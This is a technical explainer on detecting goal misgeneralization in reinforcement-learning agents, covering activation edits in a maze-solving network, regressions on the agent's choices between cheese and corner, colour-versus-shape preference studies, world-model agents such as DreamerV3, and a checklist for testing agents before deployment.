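Changing the weights worked. The researcher retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one only for killing cows, then copied some of the changed weights back into the original agent. Copying between 500 and 50,000 weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for the original agent to match the retrained copy on the new reward. The researcher suspects that these weights strengthen simple habits the agent already had, such as collecting coal when it is nearby, and sees no sign of a general setting that could be changed to any goal.

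The transplant shows that a small change in the weights is enough to make the agent pursue cows. It doesn't show that the original agent was pursuing them, because the extra training may have added that goal. The transplant is therefore less useful for diagnosing an agent's existing goals than a location edit, which leaves the weights unchanged and shows how they make the agent behave.

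## Agents that pursue several goals

The maze mouse goes to the cheese in some mazes and to the top-right corner in others, so the question of which one it pursues has no single answer. The toy agent with weights (0.5, 0.5) was a simple example. For such agents, it is more useful to ask how much each feature matters and in which situations. The Heist agent also has several targets, but it collects them in a fixed order, whereas the cheese and the corner compete for the same move.

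### Predicting the choice at a decision square

Mini and colleagues ran the agent trained on the 5 by 5 region in 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 in which it had to choose between the cheese and the corner. It reached the cheese in 71.4% of them, so someone who always predicted "cheese" would be right 71.4% of the time. They then used logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of measurements into a probability. With three distances as the measurements, its accuracy was 82.4%:

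$$P(\text{cheese}) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-(1.355 - 1.405\,d_1 - 0.577\,d_2 - 0.516\,d_3)\right)}$$

Here d₁ is the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, d₂ is the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, and d₃ is the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese. All three coefficients are negative, so the mouse is less likely to reach the cheese when any of these distances is longer.

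The distances must be in rescaled units, because in squares the formula would give a probability near zero in most mazes. Suppose they are standardized, as is common, so that 0 is the average distance and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The formula then gives the mouse a 79% chance of reaching the cheese in an average maze, and a 49% chance if the cheese is one standard deviation farther from the corner. The formula is still wrong in 17.6% of mazes, so the distances leave much of the behavior unexplained.

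The team started with eleven measurements. Six of them beat the 71.4% baseline on their own, each with a negative coefficient. Combining the six in one regression raised accuracy to 84.1%, but some of the coefficients became positive. The coefficient for the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square became +1.142, as if the mouse preferred cheese that was more steps from the corner.

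This happens when predictors are strongly correlated. If two distances are nearly equal in every maze, the data determine only the sum of their coefficients, just as training determined only the sum of the toy agent's weights. Coefficients of +1 and −2 predict almost the same behavior as −0.5 and −0.5. The variance inflation factor is a standard measure of this problem. It is 1 for a predictor unrelated to the others, and values above 4 are a warning sign. It was about 108 for the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square, mainly because the predictors also included the distance to the top-right 5 by 5 region.

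Mini and colleagues therefore kept only the three distances whose coefficients had the same sign in all 2,000 random splits of the data. The inflation factors for these three are 1.05, 4.64 and 4.66. The paper gives one of them, d₃, a coefficient of +0.523 in the six-variable regression, but a post by Peli Grietzer, who did the statistics, gives −0.523. The negative value fits the claim that the sign never flipped.

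They also fitted the same regression to thirteen agents from the series, using about 550 mazes for each. These agents were trained with cheese regions from 3 by 3 to 15 by 15.

| Distance | Coefficient in the main agent | Accuracy without this distance | Coefficients across thirteen agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% | −2.286 to −1.212 |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% | −1.606 to −0.276 |
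| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% | −0.745 to +0.150 |

The first two distances have negative coefficients in every agent. The coefficient for straight-line distance to the cheese is negative in nine agents, zero in three and positive in the agent trained on the 14 by 14 region. The coefficients don't shrink steadily as the training region grows, although one might expect agents trained with more varied cheese positions to be less drawn to the corner.

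Mini and colleagues conclude from the effect of straight-line distance that seeing cheese nearby activates the agent's pursuit of it. The evidence for this is weak. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese have a correlation of 0.886, and when Grietzer repeated the analysis on another 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. In his post, he expresses only weak confidence that this distance has an effect.

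The evidence that the number of steps matters is stronger because the team varied it directly. They edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became less likely to turn toward the cheese. They looked at its first move at the decision square rather than its success rate, because a longer path gives the mouse more chances to go astray even if its preference stays the same.

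The distance from the cheese to the corner matters most for the diagnosis. If an agent gave the cheese and the corner separate fixed values, and discounted each by the number of steps to reach it, its choices would not depend on the straight-line distance between them. Grietzer takes the effect of this distance as evidence for several competing impulses, each stronger in situations like those where training rewarded it. He also describes a simpler agent that could produce the same effects, which gains a little at every step from being near the corner and a fixed amount from the cheese. He doubts that it would fit, but the post doesn't test it. One commenter objected that this network may be too weak to generalize from, and predicted that better maze solvers would look more like agents that simply seek cheese.

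### Making the agent pay for a feature

A decision square is informative because the mouse has to give up one goal to pursue the other. Ordinary play often lacks such choices. The post *team shard status report*, by the group behind the maze work, gives the example of an OpenAI agent that can craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft in as little as four minutes. The intermediate steps usually lie on the most efficient path to the pickaxe, so watching the agent doesn't show whether it values those steps for their own sake.

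The detour test puts a feature off the agent's best route. An agent that leaves the route to reach the feature gives something up for it, and the length of the detour it accepts measures how much. Suppose the agent is n steps from a goal worth V. Visiting a feature worth v takes a steps and adds k steps to the whole trip, and each step of delay multiplies a value by γ. The agent should make the detour if

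$$\gamma^{a} v > V\left(\gamma^{n} - \gamma^{n+k}\right)$$

With V = 10, γ = 0.95, n = 10 and a = 5, a detour of two extra steps is worthwhile if v is above 0.75, and a detour of four if v is above about 1.4. An agent that accepts two extra steps but refuses four therefore values the feature at between 0.75 and about 1.4. A refusal alone gives only an upper limit on the value. The Keys and Chests agent passes the test for keys, since it went out of its way for keys it could never use.

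Taking a detour to a feature doesn't prove that the agent is pursuing it either, because agents also wander. The control, as with the invisible coin in CoinRun, is to count how often the agent visits the same spot when it can't see the feature. If the network has no memory, an experimenter can also run the detour test by editing the activations to encode cheese positions farther and farther from the path to the corner. Each edit needs a matching run with real cheese, as with retargeting.

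The test is harder to interpret when the agent can reason about it. In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025), Claude Opus 4 moved between rooms with different content, and in some conditions entering a room brought a cost or reward. When there were costs, it switched to weighing them against benefits. Rewards disrupted its stated preferences. It also visited preferred and aversive rooms in sequence and described this as a test of its own beliefs, so its visits to an aversive room were not evidence that it liked the room.

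### Color, shape and the random seed

The cheese and the corner differ in position, but the features of a single object can also be confounded. Langosco and colleagues trained a maze agent to reach a yellow line. When given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it usually chose the gem, so it seemed to pursue yellow things.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The game shrinks each image from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64 before the agent sees it. In a sample of 100 levels, this made the red line invisible in about half, but the gem in only about 20%. So in many trials the agent could not have chosen the line by sight.

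They built a simpler version with 5 by 5 mazes, no dead ends and objects in pure colors. They trained 100 agents to reach a yellow line, using the same procedure but different random seeds, which set the network's initial weights and the training levels. They tested each agent on the same 1,000 levels. An agent heading for one object sometimes steps on the other by accident. This happened about 20% of the time with an invisible object, so they counted choosing an object in 80% of levels as a full preference for it.

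Most of the agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment, but several had no preference and still navigated well. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents preferred the line, while others still preferred the gem. An experimenter who trained one of the line-preferring agents and tested it only with a green line would have concluded that it pursued shape.

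Their explanation is that the agent finds its goal by brightness in one color channel, so "color" and "shape" are the wrong categories for describing what it prefers. The agent receives three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, and yellow is bright in the red and green grids and dark in the blue one. An agent that learned to find its goal in the green grid can see the yellow gem and the green line, but a red line is dark there. It will choose the gem over the red line, which looks like a preference for color, and may choose the green line over the gem, which looks like a preference for shape. An agent that uses the red grid will choose the gem over the green line. Nothing in training favors the red grid or the green one, so the random seed can determine which the agent uses.

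To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on black backgrounds and offered each a green line and a red line. About half preferred the green line. If the explanation is right, those agents should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. A regression across the agents gave an R² of 0.56, so the explanation accounts for a little over half of the variation. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well. The researchers also trained 100 agents on a red line, which is visible in only one grid, and expected no ambiguity. Those agents still split about evenly between a yellow line and a red gem, and the researchers can't explain why.

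Anyone planning an edit should therefore consider candidate goals that include features people don't have names for. If an agent responds to brightness in the green grid, ablating a "yellow" representation would test the wrong hypothesis.

### One score for each object

Brown and Young measured preferences on a larger scale. They used twelve training goals, one for each combination of three colors and four shapes. They trained one agent on each goal, then trained copies of each agent further on each of eight goals, which gave 12 + 96 = 108 agents. They offered every agent 276 pairs of objects, including objects with a color and shapes that were never part of a training goal, and ran 100 episodes per pair.

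They asked whether one number per object could summarize an agent's choices. In their model the probability of choosing A over B is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \sigma\left(\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If A's score is 1 above B's and B's is 1 above C's, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time, B over C 73% of the time, and A over C 88% of the time. No set of scores would fit an agent that chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of each agent's pairs and used them to predict its choices on the rest. The object with the higher score was the one the agent chose more often in 89.73% of cases. That figure excludes near-ties and covers almost 300 agents, including the 108 and some trained with a distracting object present.

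This is a strong result, since nothing in training required the agents to be consistent about pairs of objects. However, each score averages over mazes with objects at random distances, so it can show that an agent prefers crosses to rings but not how much farther it would walk for a cross. The maze regression suggests that distance can decide which object the agent chooses.

Many preferences came from earlier training. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still strongly preferred blue things and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded either. The other two-stage agents also kept preferences from their first stage, so an experimenter who knows only the latest training task may overlook some candidate goals. Agents also preferred some features of their training target more strongly than others. An agent trained on a red cross went for crosses more than for red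 things, while one trained on a red diamond went for red things and only weakly preferred diamonds.

These agents gave shape more weight than color, whereas most of the yellow-line agents seemed to do the opposite. Visibility may partly explain the difference, because Brown and Young drew each object 16 pixels wide, while objects in the largest original mazes can shrink to one or two pixels. But the agents in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's simplified mazes could see the shapes, and most still chose the yellow gem over the red line.

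Brown and Young also predict an agent's preferences from its training history, with a method they call latent policy gradients. They represent the agent by ten numbers w, one for each color or shape. An object with features φ has the value v = φ · Sw, where the matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns each feature and how far training on one feature spills over to another. The method then simulates training by changing w in whatever direction makes the simulated agent more likely to reach its goal. If a stage runs to completion, the update is

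$$w = w_0 + \frac{\tau^{-1} - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\|S^{T}\phi\|^2}\, S^{T}\phi$$

where w₀ holds the numbers from before the stage and τ controls how firmly the agent ends up pursuing the goal.

For example, suppose S leaves the features separate and equal, τ is 1 and all values start at zero. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond 0.5 each, for a total of 1. If the next goal is a red cross, the agent already values it at 0.5 because it is red, and training splits the remaining 0.5 equally between red and cross. Red ends at 0.75, diamond stays at 0.5 and cross ends at 0.25, half of what it would have gained had the agent trained only on the red cross.

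Brown and Young fitted 57 settings, shared by all 298 agents, so that the simulated choices matched the real ones. The method predicted the agent's more frequent choice about 88% of the time, counting reaching neither object as a possible outcome. Settings fitted only to agents with one training stage also predicted the two-stage agents well. Ignoring the order of the stages made the overall fit only slightly worse, so the order matters less than the example might suggest.

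The word "latent" is misleading alongside latent edits, because the ten numbers summarize behavior. The researchers did not read them from the networks, which have 4.8 million parameters. A network could make the same choices without any activation that corresponds to the value of "cross". The method can suggest which features to look for and how strong their effects should be, and researchers can then use edits to test whether the network contains them.

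### How many mazes and how many edit sizes

A preference profile would give the strength of each candidate feature in each kind of situation. The edits in the maze network don't yet provide one. Mini and colleagues tested their steering vectors on 100 mazes and measured retargeting at only one tuned size for each set of channels.

A hundred mazes are enough to show that an edit has a large effect. If an agent chooses the cheese in about half of them, the margin of error is roughly 10 percentage points. A profile needs more mazes because it has to measure each kind of situation separately. Dividing each of the three distances into near and far gives eight kinds of maze, and 100 of each makes 800. Random mazes won't fill all eight groups evenly, because the path to the cheese is usually long when the straight-line distance is long, so the experimenter has to build some by hand.

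In the regression, about 550 mazes gave the same signs as the full set for the two distances to the cheese, but reversed their order of importance. With about 550 mazes, the main agent's coefficients were −0.348 for steps and −0.745 for straight-line distance. With the full set, they were −0.577 and −0.516. Ranking two closely related influences takes thousands of random mazes or, better, mazes built to vary one while holding the other fixed.

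The useful range of edit sizes runs from the feature's natural value to its value when the feature is absent. If the agent's choice changes only once in that range, four edits, each at the midpoint of the interval that remains, locate the change to within a sixteenth of the range. Testing five fixed sizes is less precise but shows whether the choice changes more than once. With 800 mazes, five sizes and two features, the test takes 8,000 runs of the network, plus as many again for control edits of irrelevant activations. This takes little compute for a network without memory. The main obstacle in the maze is that there is still no representation of the corner that an experimenter can turn down as well as up.

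An edit may have no effect at any size because it is the wrong edit. In *Policy Gradient Steering*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2026) trained a memoryless agent to reach a goal by either of two routes and tried to steer it to the upper one. They added the average difference between activations from upper-route and lower-route runs, but the agent took the upper route with probability 0.41, compared with 0.43 without the edit. At the square where the routes split, the agent sees the same image whichever way it goes, so the difference there is exactly zero. The average difference therefore came entirely from squares the agent reached after choosing.

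Their own method instead calculates how each activation affects the probability of the actions that led to the preferred route, and it raised the figure to 0.82. This shows that the policy was steerable at a layer where the contrast had found nothing, but it doesn't reveal a hidden preference, since the method optimizes for the route the experimenter asks for. The cheese vector avoids the contrast's problem because its two images differ at the same square.

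Poupart and colleagues choose the size of an edit by how much it changes the action probabilities overall. That is sensible for controlling an agent, but it would spoil a comparison between goals. If the experimenter scales the cheese edit and the corner edit until they change the probabilities equally, the difference in their influence disappears. For a diagnosis, each edit should cover the same share of its feature's natural range, and the experimenter should measure how much each one changes the agent's behavior.

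These results describe one trained network. Drawing conclusions about the training procedure requires repeating the test on many networks, and rarer preferences require more of them. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line and found one that navigated well and strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line. If the true rate is 1 in 512, a study of 100 agents would include no such agent about 82% of the time. Brown and Young trained each of their agents with a single seed, so some of the differences they attribute to training history may be due to chance.

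## Agents that choose actions with a learned world model

The maze mouse and the CoinRun agents go from an image to an action in one pass through a network. Some agents also learn a world model, which predicts how the situation will change after an action and what reward will follow. Such an agent has several components, each with its own output, so an experimenter can check whether each output depends on the coin or the end of the level.

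Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe an agent of this kind called DreamerV3. Its encoder summarizes each image x_t as a set of numbers z_t, and a recurrent network keeps a memory h_t of earlier states and actions:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad z_t \sim q(z_t \mid h_t, x_t)$$

The agent samples z_t from the probabilities that the encoder outputs. Together, h_t and z_t form the latent state. A reward predictor estimates the current reward from this state, which the critic and the policy also use. A dynamics predictor can also estimate z_t from h_t alone, without an image. This lets the agent imagine a sequence of up to 16 states, in which the policy chooses each action and the dynamics predictor estimates the next z_t.

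Training the decoder to reconstruct the image from the latent state favors a latent state that includes the coin, even if the policy never uses it. The CoinRun agents' training did not do this. In DreamerV2, the previous version, training the policy and critic doesn't affect the latent states, according to *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (2020). Small objects can still get lost. *RolloutFaith* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested three world models on the Atari game Breakout. Its ball detector found no ball in any of 1,992 frames predicted by DreamerV3, but found one in 86.4% of the frames from DIAMOND, another world model.

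### Two places to edit

An experimenter can edit the latent state that the agent infers from the current image, for example by overwriting the coin's position, so that the policy acts on a false position. One step later, the encoder processes a new image showing the coin's true position. Suppose the new position in the latent state is 0.2 times the old one plus 0.8 times the one in the image. If the coin is at 10 and the edit sets its position to 2, the position returns to 8.4 after one image and 9.68 after two. The experimenter therefore has to repeat the edit after every image, as in the maze. An edit might last longer while the coin is off screen, because no image shows its true position.

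An experimenter can also edit the imagined sequences. DreamerV3 uses these only to train its policy and critic, and chooses each real action from the current state without looking ahead. Editing the imagined states of a trained DreamerV3 therefore shows how its reward predictor and critic respond, but doesn't change its actions. Further training on the edited sequences could change its behavior, but it could also create the preference the experimenter wants to detect.

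Other agents look ahead before they act. *DREAMSTEER* (2026) describes a robot controller that samples several action sequences from its policy, predicts their outcomes with a world model, and carries out the sequence with the best predicted outcome. Editing the predicted states in such an agent can change which actions it chooses.

Editing only the first imagined state may not be enough. No new image will overwrite the edit, but the dynamics predictor can still undo it in later states. If the predictor learned from levels with the coin at the end, it may put the coin back beside the wall when the end of the level comes into view.

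The effect of an edit can also fade. Yao and colleagues measured this in DreamerV3, DIAMOND and a third world model, STORM, on three tasks that included CoinRun. They replaced activations with those the model computes from real images, a form of resampling, then let the model predict eight more steps. In one CoinRun example, the edit raised the accuracy of STORM's predicted terrain from 72.2% to 96.4%. Eight steps later the accuracy was 70.0%, compared with 61.3% without the edit. Editing improved later predictions in all nine combinations of model and task, but in five of them the benefit shrank as the predictions went further ahead.

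In DreamerV3, the edits entered through z, but their effects persisted through h. Restoring z to its unedited value one step later left most of the effect on subsequent steps, but restoring h removed it. An experimenter who overwrites the coin's position in z may therefore leave an older copy in h. Overwriting is still safer than adding a vector at every step, since the additions could accumulate in h.

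Finding the coin in the latent state is a separate problem. Vakalis (2026), in *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models*, tried to read task variables from several parts of DreamerV3's state. This worked across checkpoints only with the encoder's probabilities, and failed with the z sampled from them and with the memory h. A search for the coin should therefore include the probabilities.

### What each plan is worth to the agent

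Consider an agent that looks ahead and compares two plans. The coin plan reaches the coin in 4 steps and stops there. The end plan reaches the end of the level in 10 steps, on a route that misses the coin. The imagined return of a plan is the discounted sum of its predicted rewards:

$$R = \sum_{\tau} \gamma^{\tau}\, \hat r_{\tau}$$

Let the discount factor γ be 0.9. A reward predictor that responds only to the coin predicts a reward of 1 for it, so the coin plan is worth 0.9⁴, or 0.656. A predictor that responds only to the end makes the end plan worth 0.9¹⁰, or 0.349. An equal mixture of the two predicts a reward of 0.5 for the coin and 0.5 for the end.

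| Reward predictor and imagined sequence | Coin plan | End plan |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards the coin | 0.656 | 0 |
| Rewards the end | 0 | 0.349 |
| Rewards both equally | 0.328 | 0.174 |
| Rewards the coin, but the sequence puts a second coin at the end | 0.656 | 0.349 |
| Rewards the coin, but the coin disappears from the sequence | 0 | 0 |

The agent chooses the coin plan in the first and third rows, so its choice alone can't distinguish a coin-reading predictor from a mixed one. A predictor with weight w on the coin and 1 − w on the end favors the coin plan whenever w is above about 0.35. The discount also matters, since with DreamerV3's discount of 0.997 the mixed predictor's returns are 0.494 and 0.485, nearly a tie.

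In the last two rows, the reward predictor is correct and the dynamics predictor is wrong. A second coin gives the same ratio between the returns as a mixed reward predictor, so an experimenter who compares only plans would confuse the two. Decoding the imagined states into images would show the extra or missing coin.

Overwriting the coin's position in every imagined state prevents both errors, but the experimenter has to stop once the agent reaches the coin. Otherwise the predictor may reward the same coin repeatedly. A plan that reached it at step 4 and stayed there until step 10 would then be worth 3.42. (As in the maze, an unnaturally large edit could also produce a response that the component never gives in ordinary play.)

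### Which component has learned the end

The reward predictor is the easiest component to test. The experimenter compares its output when the agent touches a coin in the middle of the level with its output when the agent touches the end wall with no coin there. If the predictor predicts reward only for the wall, it has learned to associate reward with the end of the level. A policy trained on imagined sequences would then go to the end to get the predicted reward. If the predictor predicts reward only for the coin and the policy still runs to the end, the error lies elsewhere. Either result is possible because the predictor, like the rest of the agent, was trained on levels where the coin was always at the end.

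*Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026) contains a likely example of a reward predictor that learned a proxy. The reward model, trained on human preferences, helps an agent choose plans that keep it on a road. The paper suggests that the model associates gray with road and green with grass. When both colors changed, the model could not reliably guide the choice among candidate plans.

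The critic is harder to interpret because it estimates future reward under the policy's own behavior. If the policy runs past the coin to the end and only the coin gives reward, a correct critic should output 0 at the start, but so could a critic that ignores the coin. The experimenter can distinguish them using states in which the policy is about to touch the coin anyway. One step before contact, if no other reward follows, a correct critic should output about 0.9 with the coin present and 0 with it removed.

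The policy's output comes last because it may disagree with the other two. Langosco and colleagues found that their CoinRun critic and policy had learned different proxies, and they point out that a policy could misgeneralize even if the critic has learned the true value function. Such disagreements are even easier to imagine in world-model agents, because the components learn from different signals. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) sorts Dreamer's components into four groups by the signals they learn from, and argues that the groups respond differently when the environment changes. *DREAMSTEER* trains the components of its robot controller on different data, so an object unfamiliar to the policy may be familiar to the world model.

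The remedy depends on which component is at fault. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a biased reward model. Improving its predictions of what its actions do could make goal misgeneralization worse, because the agent would plan more competently toward the wrong goal.

Poor predictions can also make an agent with the right goal look as if it had the wrong one. Vakalis compared five sizes of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans with a world model, on a task in which a simulated cheetah runs. Models with larger errors in predicting task variables tended to earn lower returns, with a rank correlation of −0.90, but reward-prediction errors stayed between 0.03 and 0.09 for all five. The largest model was among the best at predicting reward and the worst at predicting the task variables, and its return collapsed. The comparison covers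 only one task and one training recipe, but an experimenter who sees an agent miss the coin should still check whether its imagined route to the coin matches what happens when it takes that route in the game.

### What researchers have edited so far

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether an agent with a learned world model pursues the coin or the end of the level. The closest work is the CoinRun part of Yao and colleagues' study, but they edited terrain rather than the coin and scored the predicted images instead of the agent's choices. A fixed random rule chose the actions, so there was no policy whose goal the edit could have revealed.

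Their results also suggest that resampling works better than edits fitted to training examples. In DreamerV3 on CoinRun, resampling improved the predicted terrain over the next eight steps by an average of 1.20 percentage points, while the best of ten fitted edits improved it by 0.38 points. Across all models and tasks, 25 of 90 fitted edits helped on the validation data but did harm on the test data. An experimenter who uses a fitted edit to move the coin should therefore check that the coin moved before drawing conclusions from the agent's behavior.

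*What Do World Models Learn in RL?* shifted activations in another world model, IRIS, along the directions of its Breakout probes. Larger shifts changed the predictions more, with correlations of at least 0.96, and shifts for the paddle had about 16 times the effect of shifts for the ball. But the paper measured how much the predictions changed, which doesn't show that the ball moved to the intended place. It also didn't test any agent's actions.

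In *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, Liu and Chen (2026) edited a recurrent model that predicts the motion of two objects that can collide. They changed its 192-number hidden state once, along at most four directions, to give one object a different velocity. The model then predicted the new motion for 12 steps without further help. The edit worked in at least two of three newly trained networks, which was the standard they had set in advance.

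An edit to position instead failed the controls for specificity, which is discouraging for a coin test because it needs a position edit. The model was also trained on examples of changed velocities. The equivalent for CoinRun would be training the world model on levels with the coin in different places, but that would remove the confounding that the test is meant to resolve.

### Finding plans in a Sokoban agent

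The best evidence that experimenters can find and edit an agent's plans comes from the Sokoban agent mentioned earlier. It has no explicit world model, and its designers used model-free reinforcement learning, which doesn't train an agent to predict what will happen next. The agent is a recurrent network that makes three passes over its layers before each move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* found that its plans emerged during training along with an ability to benefit from extra computing time.

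The direction channels that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* identified hold these plans. If a box is on a square where one of these channels is highly active, the agent will push the box in that channel's direction. The researchers classed 59 of the 96 channels as holding plans. They erased what these 59 channels carried over from the previous step, but let the network recompute them from the current image. This lowered the share of levels the agent solved by 57.6%. Erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%, and erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

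The researchers also edited the channels to change the agent's next move, and tested this on 10,000 moves. Editing the channels that hold box and agent movements succeeded 88.1% of the time. Editing only those for agent movements succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 20.7% for edits based on a probe. The researchers explain that the probe-based edits did worse because the probes also gave weight to channels that only correlate with the plan.

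The network seems to have learned part of a world model anyway. Its weights extend a plan from one square to the square the next move would reach. Obstacles produce negative activations that spread back along a path and cancel it, so another path can replace it. Four other networks trained from different seeds had the same mechanisms.

Editing a planned path shows that the agent follows its plan, but not which feature the plan was meant to reach. To find that out, an experimenter would have to edit what the plan starts from. In Sokoban, the network builds plans forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and eight channels mainly represent where the targets are. If designers trained such an agent with every target beside some other object, an experimenter could edit the represented positions of the target and the object in turn and see which one the backward plans start from.

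## Testing an agent before deployment

Mini and colleagues picked their maze network partly because they already knew that it misgeneralized. A developer who tests an agent before releasing it doesn't know how it will fail, or whether it will, so it helps to fix the steps in advance:

1. List everything that coincided with reward in training. Include features without everyday names, such as brightness in one color channel, and habits without a target, such as moving right. Add an entry for "something else".
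2. Write down what each candidate predicts for every edit, before running any of them.
3. If a level can separate the candidates, build it first, since moving the real coin is often enough.
4. Find the activations that carry each feature, using levels where the features don't coincide.
5. Remove, strengthen and move each feature, at several sizes within its natural range.
6. Run control edits of matching size, and make the same change in the environment itself wherever possible.
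7. Report how often the test gives a wrong answer, and how many levels and trained networks the result comes from.

The second step, recording a prediction before making the edit, is easy to skip. Turner moved the peak in channel 55 on a hunch, and Mini and colleagues admit that he didn't record a prediction first. The mouse went where he hoped, so the omission hardly mattered. A recorded prediction matters more when a result is ambiguous, because expectations shift quickly. Early in the project, Turner gave a 50% chance that the vector method would work on agents that play Atari games. He lowered this to 30% after a few other vectors failed in the maze, then raised it to 80% five days later.

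### Controls and error rates

A random edit can be a poor control because it may disrupt the model too much or barely affect it. In the maze, adding random numbers wrecked the mouse's navigation. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes the opposite problem in language models. Later layers may barely respond to a random direction, so a random edit does almost nothing and any real edit looks impressive by comparison. The paper's control was the difference between the activations at two random positions in chat text, since the model computes both itself. The maze equivalent would be the difference between the activations for two random mazes with the cheese on the same square.

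The test also needs agents whose goals the developer already knows. For CoinRun, these could include agents trained with the coin in random places, which should turn around when an experimenter edits their internal representation to place the coin behind them. If they don't, the lack of an effect in the agent under test is very weak evidence about its goal.

Suppose the coin edit turns around 70% of known coin-seekers, and 5% of known end-seekers by accident. If the developer starts out thinking the two goals equally likely and the agent turns around, then

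$$P(\text{coin-seeker}\mid\text{turns}) = \frac{0.5\times 0.7}{0.5\times 0.7 + 0.5\times 0.05} \approx 0.93$$

If the agent still goes right after the edit, the same calculation gives a 24% chance that it seeks the coin. Testing the edit on more levels may not lower this probability, because an edit to the wrong activations fails on every level.

Testing an agent on more levels gives a better estimate of how often it fails to go for the coin. But even if it goes for the coin in all 300 random levels, its true failure rate could be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

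### Goals that nobody listed

The calculation above assumes that the agent seeks either the coin or the end. Suppose the developer edits both features, with the same error rates, and the agent keeps going right each time. A coin-seeker would do this with probability 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.285, and so would an end-seeker, so the two remain equally likely. The developer might keep choosing between them and overlook the possibility that the agent simply has a habit of moving right. If the developer had initially given this habit a 10% probability, the result would raise it to 26%.

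The method's main weakness is that an edit can only test a feature someone has thought of. The maze team ran into this problem when they dismissed mazes where neither the cheese nor the corner explained the agent's behavior. They later described the agent's goals as richer than those two. A developer can guard against the same error by starting with the test levels where the listed candidate goals predict the agent's behavior worst.

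The developer can also find candidates in the behavior that remains after an edit. For example, they could subtract the cheese vector, collect the squares where the mouse moves differently than it would in a maze without cheese, and look for something those squares have in common. The developer can also remove all the listed features at once. If the agent still navigates well and still prefers some destination, something not on the list is attracting it.

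An odd result can be a statistical artifact rather than a sign of an undiscovered goal. In an early regression, Mini and colleagues found that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the decision square was farther from the top-right corner. The effect reversed when they used that distance as the only predictor, so it probably came from correlations among the distances, like the flipped signs in their later regression.

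Testers can map an agent's behavior systematically without a hypothesis about why it fails. Abdel Sadek and colleagues kept a maze's walls and the mouse's starting square fixed and tested each agent with the cheese in 122 different places. Some agents did well with the cheese in most places but badly when it was in certain "blind spots".

Language models can also propose candidates. *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) introduces Obj-Disco, which does this for the reward signals used to train such models. It examines how a model's behavior changes during training, proposes an objective in plain words, checks how much of the reward that objective explains, and then looks for another to explain the rest. It consistently recovered over 90% of the reward behavior, including in settings where the researchers knew the objectives. However, its language model judges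 may be biased, and it describes what training rewarded, which isn't always what the agent learned to pursue.

### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

If the test shows that the agent pursues the wrong goal, the obvious remedy is more varied training. Randomizing the coin in 2% of levels made the failure much rarer in CoinRun, but the designers had to know that the coin's position was the thing to vary. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a kind of training that doesn't require anyone to name the proxy. It uses regret, the amount by which a policy π falls short of the best possible return on a level θ:

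$$G^R(\pi;\theta) = \max_{\pi'} V^R(\pi';\theta) - V^R(\pi;\theta)$$

Ordinary training maximizes the average return over a fixed mix of levels. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels. An agent that scores 0 on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average could produce an agent that ignores the coin. The paper proves more generally that such an agent can count as nearly optimal whenever the share of separating levels is no larger than the shortfall that training tolerates. The proof shows only that this failure is possible.

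Minimax regret training instead minimizes regret on the worst mix of levels an adversary can choose. Against an agent that ignores the coin, the adversary would pick only levels with the coin elsewhere, and the agent's regret there could be as high as 1. If a policy can see the whole level and is within 0.01 of the optimum for this objective, it is also within 0.01 of the best possible return on any mix of the available levels.

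The tests used three small grid worlds. In the first, the cheese is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. In the second, it is usually on a dish. The third is a version of Keys and Chests in which training levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but test levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The share of training levels in which the goals could be told apart ranged from 0.001% to 10%, with extra runs at 0% and 100%.

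With ordinary training, agents pursued the proxy until about 10% of levels separated the goals, or about 1% in the dish world. The researchers found that these agents hadn't just become incompetent, since they earned high returns on ordinary levels and often reached the proxy on levels that separated the goals.

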